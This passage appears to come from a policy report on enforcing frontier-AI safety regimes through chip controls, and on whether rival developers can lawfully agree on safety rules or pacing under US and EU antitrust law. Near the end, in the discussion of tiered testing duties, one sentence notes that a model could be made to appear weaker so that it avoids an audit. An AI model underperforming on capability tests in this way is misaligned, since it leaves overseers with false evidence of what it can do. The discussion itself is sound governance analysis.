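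Someone must also check what the chips are doing. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that its owner hasn't reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which protects the company's secrets. An honest company could fail the test if its chips were busy serving customers, so it would still need to supply usage records.

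Existing export controls give some idea of how well denying chips works. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

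Some developers also get around the controls. According to the publication Transformer, another Chinese developer, Moonshot, almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the chips had been smuggled into China or that Moonshot had used them remotely in Thailand. A members-only rule would therefore have to cover rented computing time as well as sales, including rentals by companies that hide their real customer.

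Refusing to sell chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to make their own. Transformer accepts that export controls speed up Chinese chip-making but argues that the delay is worth having in the meantime. A safety regime that relied on chips would face the same trade-off, and it would have less influence over outsiders as they found other suppliers. Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge concentrations of compute. Denying an outsider chips would do much less to stop it if better algorithms let developers train these models with far fewer chips, or if companies could spread training across many small sites.

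## May rival developers lawfully agree on safety rules, and do such rules shut out competitors?

Developers could break competition (antitrust) law by agreeing to train more slowly, or to withhold chips or AI services from a competitor that refused their safety rules. The law requires rivals to decide for themselves what they sell, when and to whom, but a shared safety regime has them settle some of these matters together. Developers can almost certainly warn one another about a security flaw, but it is much more doubtful whether they can lawfully promise one another to delay a launch. Smaller companies also complain that the leading developers would write rules that no one else could afford to follow.

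### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US law on agreements between companies is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a baker who promises a loaf to one shop can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay its launch doesn't break it.

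Courts treat some agreements between rivals as unlawful in themselves, or "per se". The standard examples are fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and simply agreeing to produce less. A court that finds such an agreement doesn't ask whether it did harm or whether the companies meant well, and executives can go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, usually because the companies have a large market share. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none could offer alone. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

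An agreement between two rival developers not to sell coding assistants for less than $30 a month is unlawful per se. If they instead design a common test for insecure code and publish each model's score, a court would weigh the effects and might well conclude that buyers benefit.

The law firm Holland & Knight considers this classification decisive for pacing. If a court saw a joint slowdown as a bare limit on output, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each chose its own timetable. Courts mostly reserve the per se rule for conduct they know well, so a judge might hesitate to apply it to something as new as a training limit. Even if the judge did not apply it, the developers would still have to show a benefit that the law recognises.

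Like the government, customers and competitors can sue, and they normally collect three times their losses if they win. A friendly administration therefore can't remove the risk by declining to prosecute.

### Why a safety motive is not enough

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

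The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether price competition led to worse engineering. Congress had chosen competition, so companies could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Many ordinary products can injure people, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

The usual argument for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar, since it says that competition pushes developers to skimp on safety and that they should therefore agree to compete less. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the 1978 ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby, but this is a fairly ordinary reading of the case.

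The ruling leaves room for safety rules that help competition work. If customers can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, a common test lets careful developers compete on safety. That argument supports a certificate or a shared test much better than a pause, which gives customers nothing new to compare. Developers could argue that a catastrophe would destroy the whole market, and that a pause therefore protects competition in the long run. A court might find that too speculative, or too close to the engineers' argument.

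### From sharing warnings to slowing down

| What rivals do together | Probable treatment in US law | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | Lawful in most forms | Mentioning launch dates, prices or training plans |
| Test each other's models | Weighed by its effects | Access to unreleased products |
| Set safety standards | Weighed by its effects | A vote that one group of competitors controls |
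| Refuse to deal with non-members | Unlawful per se in some cases, otherwise weighed by its effects | Withholding something a rival can't compete without |
| Slow development | Possibly unlawful per se | A common date or limit, with no joint product |

Sharing threat information has the clearest legal protection. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to break that law by properly sharing technical details of cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as the signatures of known threats and ways to defend against them, not prices, costs or business plans. In 2015 Congress added a legal exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, though it originally set that law to expire after ten years.

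In the earlier example, A finds that a common training method lets models get around access restrictions. Its engineers can describe the method and the repair to B, C and D. They should not mention that A is postponing its launch by six weeks, because B could use that to time its own launch, and a court could treat the disclosure as the start of an agreement. Safety information is sometimes harder to separate from commercial information, since a warning that a model has acquired a dangerous new skill also reveals to competitors how good the model is.

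When developers test each other's models, the main legal risk is that each learns what the other is about to sell. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating would reduce this risk because it would cover only models already on the market. Independent testers could examine unreleased models with less legal risk if they gave each company only its own results.

Standards are common and usually lawful, but competitors have abused them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential US fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Members voted 394 to 390 against including plastic pipes. The steel companies claimed to be worried about fire, and plastic does raise real questions about toxic fumes, but the Supreme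 Court let a verdict against the largest steel producer stand. An AI standards body that let three large developers outvote everyone else would be open to the same accusation of using safety rules to exclude competitors.

A joint refusal to deal carries more legal risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had unfairly denied its heater a seal of approval, and that the association's members then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the heater. The Court held that this conduct, if proven, would violate antitrust law. A cloud company and several developers would be doing something very similar if they agreed to deny computing power to an uncertified rival.

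The Court later took a milder view of groups without much power, holding in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a shop, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. So a safety body can probably limit its newsletter to members. But the more a members-only benefit pressures outsiders to join, the more likely a court is to find that they need it to compete.

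This also affects the training limit in the earlier computing example, where D could buy the members' AI services and train its own models on the output. A, B and C could each ban that in their own terms of service. If they agreed to refuse to sell to D to keep it from overtaking them, the agreement would give D strong evidence for a lawsuit. A government rule on who may buy chips would avoid the problem, because a seller that obeys a regulation has not made an agreement with its rivals.

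Joint slowing carries the most legal risk, and using an intermediary doesn't necessarily reduce it. Under the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, each developer would sign only with the auditor. A federal appeals court considered a similar structure in 2000. The retailer Toys "R" Us had separately persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses, and each toy maker had agreed on condition that its competitors did too. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. Developers that signed with an auditor only because their rivals were signing would be in much the same position.

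### Joint research and standards bodies

Two US statutes give some cooperative work extra protection. Congress passed a law on joint research in 1984, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying project by its effects and can't treat it as automatically illegal. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of three times its losses.

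The act would cover a joint project by A and B to detect deception in AI models, but not a clause in which they promised to limit their separate training. It generally excludes restrictions on research that a member does outside the project, and exchanges of information about prices, sales and marketing that the project doesn't need. A pacing agreement consists mostly of restrictions on work outside the project, so developers can't protect it by attaching it to a research programme.

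The other statute, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, extends similar protection to bodies that write voluntary standards and check whether products meet them. A body qualifies only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could perhaps be set up this way. But the act protects the organisation, not the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be open to antitrust claims if they used the authority's meetings to agree on launch dates.

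A less obvious option is the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive agreement would not be enough, and it is debatable whether slower AI development helps national defence. Still, the Act already provides something close to the "government mediation" that Amodei asked for. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, according to the summary of his argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

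### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is even more explicit about slowing innovation. It prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though the companies had been allowed to discuss the technology.

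The case should also worry people who care mainly about safety. Carmakers that met to discuss cleaner engines ended up relieving one another of the pressure to build them. If AI developers agreed on a common level of testing, they could similarly discourage a member from testing more.

European law allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and don't eliminate competition. Felstead notes that the EU considers joint research especially likely to promote progress when the partners have complementary skills. The EU automatically exempts some research partnerships, but direct competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which the leading developers would probably exceed. European courts have sometimes allowed professional bodies to restrict competition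 for a legitimate public purpose, a more generous approach than the ruling in the American engineers' case. They don't make this allowance for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

### Amodei's waiver and the officials' answers

In a 2024 submission to a US agency, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permitted. Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay, asking for a "narrow waiver" to cover some of the companies' talks about safety, though he did not think officials had to attend them. Holland & Knight point out that the coordination he had in mind could extend to the amount of computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI.

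Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and compared the work to airlines' long cooperation on safety (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

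Both companies may be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Sharing warnings and writing test standards probably needs no waiver, but agreeing to limit training probably does. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed shared thresholds that developers would promise not to cross, which comes closer to raising the problem Amodei described. Lehane's comparison with airlines doesn't help much with such a promise, since airlines share accident reports but don't agree to limit how many planes they fly.

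US officials were skeptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he called this his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two former Biden administration officials partly agreed. Former FTC chair Lina Khan said that existing laws already applied to dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety and security needed no exemption because the law didn't forbid it. Mondaq quotes all three.

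Stanley Woodward, who headed the antitrust division in September, was more open to changing the official guidance. He said the government was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. As of 17 September no company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

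The department's position may also depend on who runs the division. In April its acting head, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to new approaches but would crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

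Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance but no exemption. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. These would help with a testing scheme that the companies could describe in detail in advance. They don't bind private plaintiffs, but courts may find them persuasive, according to Mondaq.

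The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December, but on a different subject. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo on how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws. In Congress, a bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. An agreement to train more slowly would not fit any of these three subjects. Kitson reported in September that the bill had been added to a defence bill.

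### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all US subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that subscribers will get less for their money. They trace the alleged agreement mostly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

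The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove an agreement. Three executives praised a proposal, which is not the same as promising to train more slowly. The only definite promise that two companies made was about embedded evaluators. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. The pauses that followed had other explanations, such as OpenAI's security incidents.

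The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is weak evidence of an illegal agreement, since US law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for laws that would restrict competition.

Public statements can still create legal risk, because the FTC can act against a company that merely invites its rivals to compete less. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks its chief executive had made about prices on a call with analysts. Amodei's situation looks quite different because he asked for the government's permission in the same essay. An executive who publicly offered to pause if three named rivals did would be taking a greater risk.

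SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November the judge had refused to let it separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does little to show whether the companies broke the law.

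In November four non-profit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and claim that the companies endanger public health. If they won, all five companies would have to stop by court order, without needing an agreement with one another.

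### Regular meetings under the White House Accord

The White House Accord calls for its six signers to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. This probably changes little in law, because rivals may already meet to discuss standards. The president can't exempt them from the Sherman Act by witnessing the signing, but he could use a power that Congress has given him, such as the one in the Defense Production Act.

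In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol said that federal officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Supreme Court answered that even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", only the procedure that Congress had laid down could give immunity from antitrust law.

AI companies may make the same argument. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, by 李, relays a report from The Information that in September the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. That instruction makes a federal prosecution over the standards less likely, and a judge might count it as a sign of good faith, but a subscriber could still sue.

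The meetings could even help a plaintiff. If all six companies delayed their next models a month after they met, the plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to the delay at the meeting. An agenda, minutes and a lawyer's presence would make this harder to argue. So would the presence of a government official, mainly because the companies would be less likely to discuss launch dates.

### Do leading developers write rules that others can't afford?

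Beyond his suspicion of cartels, Ferguson said AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. Regulation could make entering the market expensive, and an exemption could stop excluded companies from suing.

Smaller developers make the same charge. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who has called the leading American labs a "cartel", wrote that a small group of companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The French developer Mistral said that some incumbents were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors", according to The Indian Express's *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Cohere and Mistral sell competing products, so they too have a commercial interest in the argument. Some lawmakers share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.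 Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but accept that properly structured safety talks could go ahead.

A rule can favour large companies without mentioning size. Suppose that testing and auditing a new model costs $10 million, whoever makes it. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion and 10% for one with sales of $100 million. The large developer also pays, but it may gain more than $10 million if the small one leaves the market. So a rule can be anticompetitive even if the leading companies that wrote it also bear its cost.

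Rules can also exclude a way of doing business. If every developer had to be able to switch off all copies of a model within an hour, no developer of an open-weight model could comply. A rule that models must lack certain dangerous abilities, even after someone retrains them, would be demanding, but many open-weight models could meet it. That rule is also easier to defend, because a dangerous model poses a greater risk when nobody can recall it.

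There are two reasonable replies to the charge. Companies might ask for both regulation and an exemption because they want rules soon and don't expect Congress to act quickly, which would be consistent with what they have said about danger. The most expensive proposals would also fall mainly on the leading developers. A cap on the largest training runs wouldn't affect Cohere if it never planned a run that large, and Hassabis's original plan exempted start-ups and academic systems. The critics' case is stronger against fixed costs that apply to everyone than against limits that only the most capable models would reach.

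Developers who are exempt from testing may still lack a say in the rules. 李 reports that the planned Standards Authority would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first evaluations and apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people worry that these developers would struggle to take part in writing the standards. They could then spend several years approaching a capability threshold that their competitors had set.

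### Keeping the rules open to competitors

Open admission criteria would answer part of the complaint that safety rules shut out competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down by-laws that let member newspapers obstruct local competitors' applications to join the news agency. An AI body should publish its conditions, apply them to every applicant and give existing members no veto over a rival. It can still reject a company with poor security, because members would be sharing dangerous information, but someone other than a competitor should assess the company's security. A requirement such as three years of funding should depend on the company's revenue, or it will exclude companies that pose no danger.

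Duties should grow with what a model can do. A small developer could run a few cheap screening tests and face the $10 million audit only if the results were worrying. This would cut its costs without exempting a small company that had built something dangerous. The tests would have to be reliable, or a developer could avoid the audit by making its model appear weaker. Several steps would also work better than a single threshold, which would give a developer just below it a strong reason to stop improving its model or stop measuring what it can do.

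Outside directors can make it harder for members to use the rules against a competitor. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers used the society's name to cast doubt on a boiler safety device. One of the volunteers worked for a rival manufacturer. A body's staff and directors should therefore not depend on the companies they judge. Independent people are hard to find in AI, because many of the best-qualified have worked for a leading developer, own its shares or hope to work there. Seats for smaller developers and customers would help, as long as the leading companies could not outvote everyone else combined.

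An excluded or uncertified developer also needs written reasons and a quick appeal decided by people outside the industry. Otherwise it would have to sue to learn whether it was rejected because of its model or because it threatened someone's sales. These safeguards largely match the conditions in the 2004 standards act, so a body that adopted them could gain legal protection and answer its critics.

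### Why broad membership cuts both ways

Broad membership usually makes an arrangement on standards or warnings easier to defend. Suppose developers A, B and C together have 60% of the market and write a testing standard without D. D can say that they designed it to suit their own models. If D joins with a vote and a right of appeal, it has much less basis for that complaint.

An agreement to slow down, by contrast, carries more legal risk when more developers join. If A, B and C delay their next models by six months, their customers can still go to D, which has a strong incentive to launch quickly. If D joins too, the agreement covers the whole market and looks much more like a cartel. Leaving D out would lower the legal risk, but it would also lose much of the safety benefit, because a single developer that crosses a training limit can defeat it.

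One way to deal with this is for a broad industry body to share warnings, certify auditors and publish test results, while each member decides its own pace based on what it learns. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that good information about rivals' progress helps companies slow down, such a body could make it easier for members to slow down without promising to do so. It would still have to be careful, because competitors who learn about each other's training progress every fortnight can coordinate without saying so, and a court might infer that they had.

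The other way is for a government to set the limit. FINRA's members follow common rules that the SEC must approve, and the Supreme Court has held that close SEC supervision can displace antitrust law. Congress could let an agency approve a training limit after hearing from D, from the smaller developers and from the customers who would have to wait. It could also let the agency end the limit when the danger passed. Developers who kept to the limit would then be safe from antitrust suits, and those who thought it was a trick to protect the leaders could challenge the agency's decision in court.
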